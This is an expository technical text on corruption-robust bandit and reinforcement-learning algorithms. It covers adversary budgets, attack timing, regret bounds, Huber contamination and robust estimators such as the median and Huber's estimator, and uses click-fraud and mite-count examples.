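# Threat models for corrupted rewards and transitions in bandits and reinforcement learning

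## What a corrupted learning problem consists of

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and learns about an option only by choosing it. In reinforcement learning, each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. The standard theory of both problems assumes that every reward is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Researchers studying adversarial corruption drop this assumption for part of the data. They let an adversary replace some of the environment's feedback and analyze how much the learner loses as a result.

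Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the problem with examples from the web. A platform that sells advertising by the click chooses an ad for each page view and earns money if the visitor clicks. In click fraud, a bot can run searches that trigger a rival's ad and never click on it, so that the ad seems unpopular and the platform shows a competitor's ad instead. Fake reviews do similar damage to a restaurant on a recommendation site. The paper also includes disturbances without malice, such as nearby building work that temporarily spoils the restaurant, so "adversary" means any source of false or unrepresentative data whose pattern the learner cannot model. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, still motivate the subject with click fraud and fake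 ratings.

### The stochastic bandit

The basic model has K arms (the options) and T rounds. In round t the learner pulls one arm, a_t, and sees a reward between 0 and 1. It sees nothing about the arms it left alone. Arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), unknown to the learner, and the noise is the difference between a single reward and that mean. If μ* is the best mean, the gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a). Regret adds up the gaps of the arms pulled:

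R(T) = μ*·T − Σ_t μ(a_t) = Σ_a Δ(a)·n(a),

where n(a) is the number of pulls of arm a.

Suppose visitors click on ad A with probability 0.6 and on ad B with probability 0.4 (real click rates are far lower, but these make the arithmetic easy). The gap of B is 0.2, so the platform loses 200 clicks on average for every thousand times it shows B instead of A. A learner that never settles on A has regret proportional to T, called linear regret, and has in effect learned nothing useful. A good learner's regret grows much more slowly.

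Two families of algorithms achieve this, and both rest on confidence intervals. After n pulls of an arm, its average reward lies within

r = √(2 log T / n)

of its true mean, except with probability at most 2/T⁴ (log is the natural logarithm). Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives this from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, and shows that all the intervals hold at once, for every arm and every round, with probability at least 1 − 2/T².

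Arm elimination pulls all the remaining arms in turn. When the upper end of one arm's interval falls below the lower end of another's, the algorithm permanently discards the lower arm. As long as every interval contains its true mean, the algorithm never discards the best arm. A worse arm can remain only while its interval overlaps the best arm's, which requires Δ ≤ 4r, or n ≤ 32 log T / Δ². It therefore adds at most about 32 log T / Δ to the regret. For the two ads and T = 100,000, that is about 1,842 lost clicks.

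Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, of which UCB1 is the standard example, never discard an arm. In each round, UCB1 pulls the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. An arm's upper end can be high because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely pulled it and the interval is still wide, so UCB1 explores without a separate exploration schedule. Its regret bounds are of the same order as those of elimination algorithms.

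### Why a little early falsification is enough

The width of a confidence interval depends only on the number of observations, so false observations narrow it as fast as genuine ones while shifting its centre away from the true mean. The algorithm then permanently eliminates arms using an interval that is narrow but wrong.

Suppose an adversary suppresses every click on A and fakes a click on every showing of B during the opening rounds. After n showings of each ad, the averages are 0 and 1. Elimination drops A as soon as 0 + r < 1 − r, which means r < 1/2, or n > 8 log T. For T = 100,000 this happens at n = 93, after 186 rounds. This timing is deterministic because the adversary fixes every observation. Some of those observations would have been the same without the adversary, since 40 per cent of A's showings would have produced no click and 40 per cent of B's would have produced one. The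 expected number of false observations is therefore 0.6 × 186, or about 112. The adversary can stop after round 186, because the learner shows B for the remaining 99,814 rounds and collects no data on A that could correct the mistake.

| Rounds T | Opening rounds under attack | Expected false observations | Regret after the attack | Bound on regret with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 186 | 112 | 19,981 | 1,842 |
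| 1,000,000 | 222 | 133 | 199,978 | 2,210 |
| 10,000,000 | 258 | 155 | 1,999,974 | 2,579 |

If the number of rounds grows tenfold, the adversary needs about 22 more false observations, and the learner's regret grows tenfold. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme observed more generally that corrupting the first O(log T) steps can make an elimination algorithm permanently discard the best arm.

UCB1 always keeps A available, but an adversary can still make it stop pulling A by turning every reward from A into 0. After m pulls of A, the upper end of A's interval is √(2 log T / m), while the upper end of B's stays above B's true mean of 0.4 as long as B's interval, which is computed from genuine rewards, contains that mean. At m = 144 the upper end for A drops to 0.3999, and UCB1 does not pull A again. At most 144 falsified pulls, spread over the run, therefore produce a regret of at least 19,971.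 Some versions of the algorithm let the interval widen slowly as rounds pass, so they return to a neglected arm from time to time, but they are vulnerable too. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved that an attacker who does not know the means can make such an algorithm pull a worse arm of the attacker's choice in all but about log T rounds, with total falsification also of order log T.

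Both algorithms are vulnerable partly because they are deterministic given the past. An adversary who has followed the history knows which arm comes next and can concentrate its corruption there.

### States, transitions and episodes

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state to the bandit. In the episodic version, the learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At step h, it observes a state x, takes an action a, and receives a reward with mean r(x, a). The environment then moves to a next state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a). A bandit is the special case of one state and one step. A policy assigns an action to each step and state, and its value is the expected total reward from following it for one episode. Regret measures how far the values of the learner's policies fall below the best value.

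The Bellman update computes the best value by working backwards from the end of the episode. With V_{H+1} = 0,

Q_h(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σ_{x′} p(x′ | x, a)·V_{h+1}(x′), and V_h(x) = max_a Q_h(x, a).

Q_h(x, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The gap of the action is V_h(x) − Q_h(x, a).

Suppose each visit to a news site has two steps. In the first, the home page shows either an article or a quiz. The article earns nothing but leaves the reader engaged with probability 0.8 and bored otherwise. The quiz earns 0.2 immediately and leaves the reader engaged with probability 0.3. In the second step, the best available action earns 0.9 on average from an engaged reader and 0.1 from a bored one. The article is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the quiz 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.54. The quiz has a gap of 0.2, the same as ad B.

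An adversary can also corrupt the transitions. If it lowers the chance that the article engages the reader from 0.8 to 0.5 in the episodes the site learns from, the article appears to be worth 0.5 and the quiz looks better, even though every reward is genuine.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to study corruption of both rewards and transitions in this setting with feedback only on the actions taken. UCBVI, a standard algorithm for the clean problem, estimates r and p by averages, adds to each estimate a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits to the state and action, and runs the Bellman update on the result. It is the counterpart of UCB1, and corrupting the initial episodes, which it relies on for exploration, harms it in the same way. Elimination transfers less well, and Lykouris, Simchowitz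 and colleagues proved that a naive version, which samples uniformly among the surviving actions, can suffer regret exponential in H even on clean data. Reaching a valuable state may require a long run of correct choices, and uniform sampling seldom makes them all.

### Five questions and one form of answer

Changing any feature of the attack on elimination changes what a defence can guarantee. A threat model specifies these features as answers to five questions.

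A corrupted learning problem specifies how much the adversary may change. In the example, it made about 112 false observations, each off by 1. The obvious repair, widening the confidence intervals to allow for false data, requires such a figure in advance. The problem also specifies what the adversary knows. It may have to choose all its falsifications before learning starts, or it may watch the learner and adapt. When the adversary acts within a round hardly matters against elimination, because the next arm is predictable, but a learner that draws its arm at random can hide the choice from an adversary that has to move first. Another part of the problem is whether the learner knows the limit on corruption. If it does, it can build in the right amount of caution from the start. Finally, the score may count either the true rewards or those the learner observed. A platform that wants real customers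 would count the true rewards, because clicks from a bot are of no use to it.

Once the five answers are in place, results tend to bound regret by the regret of the clean problem plus a term for the corruption. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proved a bound of this kind for an algorithm that does not know the amount of corruption. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is Σ 1/Δ(a), summed over the worse arms, plus K times the total corruption. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes the additive form as a standard benchmark for robust algorithms.

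The earlier bound of Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme for unknown corruption multiplied the clean regret by the corruption term instead of adding them. The difference is large when gaps are small. With 10 arms, a million rounds and gaps of √(K/T), about 0.003, the clean regret is of order √(KT), about 3,160. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the corruption term in the additive bound equals the clean regret when total corruption reaches 316. The multiplicative bound is already ten times the clean regret at a total corruption of 1.

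Some loss from corruption is unavoidable. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme gave a short argument for this under true-reward scoring. If two arms have a gap of 1 and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess, and it loses C/2 on average. A robust algorithm can at best keep the loss per unit of corruption from growing with T. In the table above, that loss grows almost in proportion to T, from about 180 lost clicks per false observation to about 12,900.

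### The words "weak" and "strong" and the letter C

Terms such as "weak" and "strong" have no settled meaning, so bounds from different papers often look comparable when they are not. Di and Gu call an adversary weak if it must fix the corruption of every action before the learner draws one, and strong if it corrupts after seeing the draw. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses "weak" for an adversary that fixes everything in advance, and "medium" for the one that Di and Gu call weak. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) applies "weak" and "strong" to measures of corruption as well as to adversaries, and argues that the two readings lead to the same guarantees.

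Papers define the corruption measure C differently. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme use it to bound the sum over rounds of the largest alteration to any arm, including arms the learner did not pull. In He and colleagues' *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022), C is the sum of the alterations to the chosen actions only, and C′ denotes the older quantity. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses C to limit the number of corrupted rounds, whatever the size of the alterations, while Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues count corrupted episodes. Papers also differ in what the adversary alters. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the adversary shifts an arm's expected reward rather than the realised draw.

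The following sections describe all of these in one vocabulary. Corruption c_t(a) is the difference between action a's feedback in round t before and after the adversary changes it. The budget on chosen actions is C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)|, and the budget on all actions is C∞ = Σ_t max_a |c_t(a)|, so C never exceeds C∞. An oblivious adversary fixes all its corruptions before learning begins, while an adaptive one responds to the history. "Weak" and "strong" refer only to an adaptive adversary's timing. A weak adversary commits before the learner's action is drawn, and a strong one sees the action first. An agnostic algorithm runs without knowing the budget. The 2018 paper's main result is for an agnostic learner facing a weak adversary with a budget on all actions, with regret measured on the observed rewards.

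## A limit on the total amount of corruption

The usual way to limit an adversary is to give it a budget for the whole run. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each round begins with the learner fixing the probability with which it will pull each arm. The environment draws a genuine reward for every arm. The adversary sees these rewards, the probabilities and the history, and may replace any of the rewards with another number between 0 and 1. Only then does the learner draw its arm and see that arm's reward. The adversary must keep the budget on all actions

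C∞ = Σ_t max_a |c_t(a)|

within a fixed limit in every possible run, however the random draws fall. Gupta and colleagues use the same sum without the fixed limit. They treat C∞ as a random quantity, since an adaptive adversary's spending depends on what the learner does, and bound the regret by whatever value it turns out to have.

### Three measures of one attack

The budget on chosen actions, C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)|, leaves out every change the learner never saw. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use this sum because their adversary sees the learner's action and has no reason to touch any other. A coarser measure ignores size altogether and counts the rounds in which c_t(a) differs from 0 for at least one arm. As long as rewards stay between 0 and 1, no change exceeds 1, so

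C ≤ C∞ ≤ number of corrupted rounds.

The three measures of corruption can differ widely. Suppose the best of ten arms always gives a reward of at least 0.5, and the adversary lowers that reward by 0.5 in 1,000 rounds. The learner pulls the arm in 100 of those rounds. The count of corrupted rounds is 1,000, C∞ (the sum of the largest change in each round) is 500, and C (the sum of the changes to the arms pulled) is 50. A regret bound of ten times the corruption would therefore be 10,000, 5,000 or 500, depending on the measure. If every reward is 0 or 1 both before and after the attack, as with clicks, each change has size 1 and the count equals C∞.

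The count suits problems in which an observation is either genuine or worthless. Gupta and colleagues use it to introduce their problem, then switch to C∞ for the analysis. They return to the count to score the learner on the uncorrupted rounds alone, which requires a definite set of such rounds. If rewards are unbounded, however, a limit on the count does not limit the error in an average, because a single corrupted round can move the average by any amount.

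Lykouris and colleagues also refine C∞ by giving each arm its own total, C(a) = Σ_t |c_t(a)|. In their bound, the term for a worse arm then depends only on the larger of that arm's total and the best arm's. The best arm's total must appear in every term because an attack can make the best arm look bad by corrupting only that arm's rewards.

None of these sums depends on when the corruption happens, although the timing affects how much harm it does. The 112 or so false observations that defeated elimination would hardly have moved either ad's average if the adversary had spread them over all 100,000 rounds. A defence against a corruption budget therefore has to work even if the adversary uses the whole budget where it does most harm.

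### Allowing for false data in the confidence interval

When the learner knows a limit C on the corruption of the rewards it sees, the simplest defence is to widen its confidence intervals. Suppose it has pulled an arm N times. Its observed average differs from the arm's true mean for two reasons. The genuine draws have an average of their own, which by Hoeffding's inequality lies within √(log(2/δ)/N) of the mean except with probability at most δ. The changes made by the adversary add up to at most C, so they move the average by at most C/N. This second part holds with certainty, whatever the adversary does. The radius of the interval becomes

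w(N) = √(log(2/δ)/N) + C/N.

Lykouris and colleagues replace δ by δ/(KT), so that the intervals for all K arms and all T rounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This puts L = log(2KT/δ) under the square root. When these intervals hold, elimination never discards the best arm, for the same reason as on clean data.

The extra width delays the elimination of worse arms. As before, an arm with gap Δ is certain to go once the radius falls below Δ/4. Solving √(L/N) + C/N = Δ/4 for N gives

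N = 4(√L + √(L + CΔ))² / Δ²,

which lies between 16L/Δ² + 4C/Δ and 16L/Δ² + 8C/Δ. The term 16L/Δ² is the number of pulls needed on clean data, so the budget adds between 4C/Δ and 8C/Δ pulls. Each of them costs Δ. The gap cancels, and the arm adds between 4C and 8C to the regret bound, whether it is nearly as good as the best arm or much worse. An arm with a small gap takes longer to rule out, but pulling it in the meantime costs proportionately less.

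Lykouris and colleagues first state the regret added by corruption as C/Δ for each arm, because their lemma allows for C/Δ² extra pulls. They later remark that this regret can be reduced to C.

With K = 10, C = 500, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, L is about 21.4. The table gives the bounds for one worse arm at three gaps.

| Gap Δ | Pulls, C = 0 | Pulls, C = 500 | Extra pulls | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
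| 0.1 | 34,266 | 68,420 | 34,154 | 3,415 |
| 0.2 | 8,567 | 24,482 | 15,915 | 3,183 |
| 0.4 | 2,142 | 9,514 | 7,372 | 2,949 |

The gap quadruples from the first row to the last, and the extra regret changes by less than 15 per cent.

If all nine worse arms have a gap of 0.1, a calculation without constants gives C/Δ = 5,000 extra pulls and 500 extra regret for each arm, or 4,500 extra regret in total. This is the extra regret of order KC that the literature reports for the method. With the constants included, the bound on total regret rises from 30,840 to 61,578, an increase of about six times KC.

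The learner makes most of the extra pulls whether or not anyone attacks. If the data are clean and the averages equal the true means exactly, ordinary elimination drops an arm with gap 0.1 after 8,567 pulls, while the version with widened confidence intervals drops it after 24,482. Lykouris and colleagues note the drawback that the method's regret is proportional to C even when there is no corruption.

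The factor K also looks unnecessary. Every interval has to allow for all 500 units of corruption because any one interval might contain them all, even though the adversary has only 500 units in total. Gupta and colleagues showed that a learner with a known budget can avoid the factor if it draws its arms at random and the adversary has to commit before the draw. Suppose the learner pulls arm a with probability n/N in each round of an N-round stage, or about n times in total. Only a share n/N of the corruption aimed at arm a then reaches the learner, so the arm's average shifts by about (n/N)·C∞/n = C∞/N. The shift depends on the length of the stage rather than on the number of times the learner pulled the arm.

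The learner can therefore reduce the effect of the corruption by making the stage longer and playing whichever arm is leading in the added rounds. It needs a stage of about C∞/ε rounds to detect gaps of size ε. By then the leading arm is within about ε of the best, so the added rounds add about C∞ to the regret in total, rather than C∞ for each arm. The total regret is then of order C∞ + Σ 1/Δ(a), up to logarithmic factors. Against an adversary that sees the draw, however, regret of order KC is unavoidable.

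### A loss no algorithm can avoid

Bogunovic and colleagues give a full proof that regret of order C is unavoidable. It compares two problems that the adversary makes indistinguishable. Both have two arms and no noise. In the first problem, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 always gives 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. The adversary sets every reward to 0 for the first C rounds, which uses at most 1 unit of corruption per round. The learner sees only zeros in either problem, so its pulls in these rounds follow the same distribution in both. It pulls arm 1 an average of n₁ times and arm 2 an average of n₂ times, where n₁ + n₂ = C. Its expected regret over these rounds is n₂ in the first problem and n₁ in the second, so it is at least C/2 in one of them.

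This argument holds even if the learner randomizes and knows both C and the adversary's entire plan. It also holds when rewards are noisy, because the adversary can subtract each reward's mean and leave the noise unchanged. However, it requires scoring the learner by true rewards. The observed rewards are all zero in those C rounds, so the learner loses nothing when scored by them.

The adversary can hide the better arm with less corruption if it moves both rewards to a value between them instead of setting rewards to zero. Suppose the arms have rewards ½ + Δ/2 and ½ − Δ/2, and the adversary changes both to ½. This uses only Δ/2 of its budget per round, so the budget C lasts for 2C/Δ rounds. In one of the two problems, the learner pulls the wrong arm at least C/Δ times during this period and loses Δ each time, so its regret is at least C. The gap Δ cancels, as it did in the analysis of the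 widened intervals. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 500, the adversary can hide the better arm for 10,000 rounds and force at least 5,000 wrong pulls, for a regret of at least 500. A smaller gap would give the same regret over a longer period, provided that the run is long enough.

### Multiplying or adding

Widened intervals increase the learner's losses even when there is no corruption, so Lykouris and colleagues looked for an algorithm that loses little on clean data and still works under an attack of known size. Their algorithm runs two copies of elimination side by side. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ and the fast copy otherwise. The fast copy has ordinary intervals and finishes quickly on clean data. The slow copy is used in so few rounds that it encounters at most 1 unit of corruption on average, and at most log(1/δ) + 3 units with probability 1 − δ. For C∞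 = 500 and δ = 0.01 this is fewer than 8 units, which slightly widened intervals can account for. When the slow copy eliminates an arm, the learner also removes it from the fast copy, because the slow copy's eliminations are more reliable.

Sampling the slow copy so rarely protects it, but also makes the adversary's budget multiply the clean regret. The slow copy still needs about L/Δ² pulls of a bad arm to rule it out, and it gets only one round in 500. In the meantime, a corrupted fast copy may keep pulling that arm, which adds about C∞·L/Δ to the regret. The general bound for K arms has a further factor of K and another logarithm. On clean data, the algorithm matches the ordinary regret up to a constant.

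In the example with nine worse arms, the clean regret Σ 1/Δ(a) is 90, ignoring constants and logarithms. The multiplicative bound multiplies this by KC∞ = 5,000, which gives 450,000. This bound is vacuous, because a learner here can lose at most 0.1 per round, or 100,000 in a million rounds. The additive bound is 90 + 5,000 = 5,090 with the factor K, and 90 + 500 = 590 without it.

Additive bounds became the standard largely because they are close to the best possible. No learner can guarantee regret below the clean regret, since the adversary may do nothing, or below order C, by the argument with identical rewards. The guarantee must therefore be at least of the order of the larger of the two, which is at least half their sum. A bound of the form "clean regret plus C" can thus be improved only by constant and logarithmic factors, while a multiplicative bound leaves a gap that grows with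 C.

Additive bounds took longer to prove in richer problems. For kernelized bandits, where the reward is a smooth function of the action, earlier work by Bogunovic and others gave a multiplicative bound even with a known budget, and left open whether an additive one was possible. Bogunovic and colleagues then proved an additive bound for linear bandits, where the reward is a linear function of d features. With a known budget and k actions, the regret is of order √(dT log(k/δ)) + C·d^{3/2}·log T, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

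The corruption term in an additive bound can still depend on the gap between arms. In their 2025 paper on policy gradients for corrupted bandits, Liu, Wang and Fang obtain a bound of K log T/Δ + C/Δ up to constants, where K is the number of arms, Δ is the smallest gap and C, the total corruption, is unknown to the learner. The C/Δ term is smaller than KC when Δ is above 1/K and larger when Δ is below it. With ten arms, the two are equal at Δ = 0.1.

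### Limits on timing and on the gap

An adversary that can use its corruption budget at any time is hard to defend against, and weaker adversaries allow simpler defences. Suppose all the corruption falls within the first C rounds, as it might if a new service attracted bots only at its launch. The learner does not know C. Gupta and colleagues observed that ordinary elimination is then enough, provided that the learner restarts from scratch at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

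Every run of elimination that begins after round C uses only uncorrupted data and has the ordinary regret. There are at most log₂ T such runs. The earlier runs, including the one in progress when the corruption stops, end before round 2C. The regret per round is at most 1, so these runs add at most 2C. The bound has no factor of K, and the algorithm does not need C as an input.

In the attack on the two ads with T = 10,000,000, the adversary corrupted the first 258 rounds and the learner lost about two million clicks. With restarts, the affected runs end at round 511, and the learner loses at most 102 clicks in them. It loses at most 2,579 clicks in each of the fifteen clean runs that follow, so the total loss is below 39,000.

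Forgetting old data protects the learner only from corruption that has already ended, so this defence fails if the adversary can wait. The restart at round 4,194,304 leaves the learner with no data at the start of a run of another 4,194,304 rounds. An adversary that saves its roughly 155 false observations until then makes elimination drop the better ad again, and the learner loses about 839,000 clicks before the next restart.

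*One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (Seldin and Slivkins, 2014) limits contamination by its effect on the gap, which is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and a worse arm. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) gives the exact condition. Up to round t, the adversary may have changed at most tΔ(a)/4 of the rewards of a worse arm a with gap Δ(a), and at most tΔ_min/4 of those of the best arm, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. Each change is at most 1, so the changes raise the worse arm's average reward over the first t rounds by at most Δ(a)/4 and lower the best arm's by at most the same amount, leaving at least half the gap.

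For the two ads with a gap of 0.2, the condition allows 0.05t changes to each. After 100,000 rounds, that is 5,000 changes per ad, about 90 times as many as the successful attack made to each. Seldin and Slivkins prove that the regret of their algorithm, EXP3++, is still polynomial in log T, with no separate term for the amount of contamination. A budget of the same size would allow a regret in the thousands.

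The condition achieves this by ruling out an early attack. It allows only 9 changes to each ad by round 186, when elimination dropped the better ad, but the attack needed about 56. Gupta and colleagues call the regime very restrictive for this reason. Lykouris and colleagues make the same objection and point out that Seldin and Slivkins also require the adversary to choose its targets without watching the learner.

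These objections are decisive for click fraud by a competitor. They matter less for steady accidental clicks, which can continue indefinitely and would exhaust any fixed budget. Even in that case, the condition can be hard to verify because the permitted share of false data depends on gaps that the learner does not know. For two ads whose click rates differ by 0.01, the permitted share is 0.25%.

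If a budget lets the adversary change at most C observations of each arm, its changes also satisfy the gap-preserving limit from round 4C/Δ_min onwards, however early it made them. For C = 500 and Δ_min = 0.1, this is round 20,000. Widening the confidence intervals by C/N has much the same effect as waiting until the corruption is too small to close the gap, and this wait accounts for the C/Δ extra pulls.

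EXP3++ estimates the gaps from the rewards it observes, which is harder under contamination. The condition limits the share of false rewards over all rounds, but the learner's own average covers only the rounds in which it pulled the arm, where the share may be larger. In *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, Seldin and Lugosi (2017) used plain averages to reduce the clean regret by a factor of log t, to order Σ (log t)²/Δ(a). They left open whether the improvement extends to contaminated data, and suspected that it would require importance weighting, which estimates the average over all rounds by dividing each observed reward by the probability of having pulled that arm.

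Zimmert and Seldin later proposed a condition that does not mention individual changes at all. It requires the observed-reward regret to be at least

Σ_t Σ_a Δ(a)·P(a_t = a) − B

for some constant B. In other words, pulling worse arms must still show up as a loss in the observed rewards, apart from a fixed allowance. The budget model meets this condition with B = 2C∞, because corruption can raise the learner's observed total by at most C∞ and lower the best arm's by at most C∞. The condition also covers changes that no budget would permit. If every ad loses 0.2 of its click rate each weekend, the total change grows without limit as the weeks pass, but the gaps stay the same and B is 0. Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, has logarithmic regret on the observed rewards in both cases, for a fixed B, without being told which of them it faces.

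## A fraction of the data contaminated

A corruption budget describes errors that eventually stop. A faulty sensor that misreads one time in twenty keeps doing so, which means that the number of false readings grows with the length of the run, and any single reading can be wrong by any amount. The statistician Peter Huber proposed a model for such data in 1964. Each observation is a draw from the mixture

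(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the genuine distribution, Q is any distribution at all, and ε is less than ½. In effect, a coin with probability ε of landing heads decides before each observation whether a draw from Q replaces the genuine one. The outliers may be arbitrarily large, and Q may differ between arms and change from round to round.

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) applies the model to a survey of academic salaries in which some respondents misread the question or convert currencies wrongly. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) uses the example of a bee-keeper who chooses a treatment against parasitic mites each year and counts the dead mites by hand. If the weekly counts followed a Poisson distribution with mean 100, their standard deviation would be 10, but the published counts cited in the paper have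 a standard deviation above 200.

When outliers are unbounded, the sum of observed rewards is useless as a measure of performance. Altschuler and colleagues therefore replace regret with the goal of identifying the arm with the highest median. The later papers keep regret but compute it from genuine rewards. The learner earns the genuine reward of the arm it pulls even when it observes a false one, so regret is still the sum of Δ(a)·n(a) over the arms.

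### Where the false observations may fall

Two other models limit the share of false data, and papers use similar words for all of them. One lets an adversary falsify at most εT of the T rounds. The other requires that at most εt of the first t rounds be false, for every t. In *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019) use the second limit for contextual bandits, where the learner sees a description of each action before choosing. For ordinary bandits, they assume each round is contaminated independently with probability ε, as in Huber's model, but they bound the size of the corruption.

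The limits differ most at the start of a run. In the attack on the two ads, the adversary needed about 112 false observations to make elimination drop the better ad after 186 rounds. With T = 100,000 and ε = 0.05, the three models allow the following.

| Model | False observations in rounds 1 to 186 | False observations in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| At most εT rounds in all | up to 186 | up to 5,000 |
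| At most εt of the first t rounds | up to 9 | up to 5,000 |
| Huber's model | 9.3 on average | 5,000 on average |

Only the first model permits the attack.

The prefix limit counts rounds without regard to the arm, so if the learner pulls some arm in only one round out of twenty, an adversary that sees the pulls can falsify every observation of that arm. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019), Niss and Tewari instead limit each arm separately, so that at any time at most a fraction ε of the rewards seen from any one arm may be false. The adversary knows the past and the future, and its false rewards may be unbounded. In Huber's model, the coin flip does not depend on which arm the learner pulls, so each arm's share of false data settles near ε without a separate rule.

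### The same share as a budget

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, contaminating a fraction ε of T rounds uses a budget of at most about C = εT. An adversary limited only by that budget has far more freedom than one limited to a fraction of the rounds, because it can choose when to corrupt rewards and can make small changes in many rounds.

As before, the adversary can force a regret of at least C by making two arms look alike until its budget runs out. For the two ads, with click rates 0.6 and 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the forced loss is 5,000 clicks over 100,000 rounds and 500,000 over ten million, growing in proportion to T. The same argument applies to the model that allows εT false rounds in total, since each falsified click counts as one round.

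Under Huber's model with the same ε, ordinary elimination copes. Only 5 per cent of the observations are false in any stretch of the run, so the observed click rate of the better ad is never below 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and that of the worse ad never above 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.43. In general, the gap between the observed means is at least

(1 − ε)Δ − ε,

which is 0.14 here. Replacing Δ = 0.2 by 0.14 in the earlier analysis, elimination drops the worse ad after at most 32 log T / 0.14² showings. The loss is at most 3,759 clicks for T = 100,000 and 5,263 for T = 10,000,000. Regret stays logarithmic even though the total corruption grows linearly.

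This works only if Δ is larger than ε/(1 − ε), about 0.053 in the example. It also relies on bounded rewards. Altschuler and colleagues point out that contamination can move a mean by ε times the range of the data. For salaries between $0 and $1 million and ε = 0.1, that is about $100,000, which could easily hide a real difference between departments.

### Averages, medians and Huber's estimator

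If rewards are unbounded, a single false value can move an average by any amount. If the better arm has mean 1 and 5 per cent of its observations are corrupted to −100, its observed mean is about −4. A confidence interval that allows only for sampling noise will not contain the true mean.

The median depends on the order of the observations, and an outlier counts the same whether it is slightly or enormously too high. Suppose that an adversary puts all its false values far above the genuine ones. The observed median is the point with half of all the data below it, and everything below it is now genuine. If F(x) denotes the share of genuine data below x, the observed median m solves

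(1 − ε)F(m) = ½, or F(m) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.05 this is the 52.6th percentile of the genuine data. Altschuler and colleagues prove that no choice of Q moves the median further up, and a symmetric argument limits the downward shift. If the genuine rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the median shifts by at most 0.066σ.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the average and the median. The average is the number θ at which the differences X_i − θ sum to zero. Huber's estimator solves the same equation after replacing every difference above a threshold β with β and every difference below −β with −β. The estimate approaches the median as β shrinks and the average as β grows.

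If nineteen weekly mite counts average 100 and a twentieth is mistakenly recorded as 10,000, the average of all twenty is 595. With β = 40 and all the correct counts within 40 of the estimate, the equation is 19(100 − θ) + 40 = 0, which gives θ = 102.1. The estimate would be the same if the wrong count were a million.

When rewards are skewed, their median differs from their mean, and Huber's estimator is off from the mean by part of that difference. Basu and colleagues bound this error by 2σ²/β when the variance σ² is finite and β is greater than 3σ. Raising β reduces the error but gives each outlier more influence. In their analysis, the error from contamination that remains even with unlimited data is at most 2βε/(p − ε), where p is the probability that a genuine reward falls within β/2 of its mean.

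A method built on Huber's estimator is therefore not automatically safe against contamination. Many bandit papers use the estimator for heavy-tailed rewards, which are genuine but occasionally very large. A suitable β for such rewards is about σ√n, which grows with the number of observations n. In experiments by Basu and colleagues, algorithms tuned this way have linear regret under contamination. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) also uses a Huber-type loss for heavy-tailed noise without contamination. In papers of this kind, ε often denotes the order of the finite moment, so a bound "for ε in (0, 1]" does not refer to a share of false data.

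Few papers still treat heavy-tailed noise and corruption together. Basu and colleagues' HuberUCB algorithm handles Huber contamination of rewards with finite variance. For linear contextual bandits, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* combines heavy-tailed noise with adversarial corruption, and notes that most earlier work on heavy tails ignores corruption.

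### A bias that more data cannot remove

Robust estimators limit the damage from contamination but cannot eliminate it. More observations reduce the sampling noise, but the share of false data stays at ε. Altschuler and colleagues use a small example to show that this limit applies to every method.

Let the genuine rewards be uniform between −1 and 1, and let c = ε/(1 − ε). If Q is uniform on the two strips from −1 − c to −1 and from 1 to 1 + c, the mixture is uniform between −1 − c and 1 + c. The same mixture arises if the genuine interval is shifted by up to c in either direction and Q is uniform on the rest of the range from −1 − c to 1 + c. Even with infinitely many observations, a learner cannot tell where between −c and c the true median lies. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identifiable. For ε = 0.05, c is 0.053, so two arms whose medians differ by up to 0.105 can produce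 identical data.

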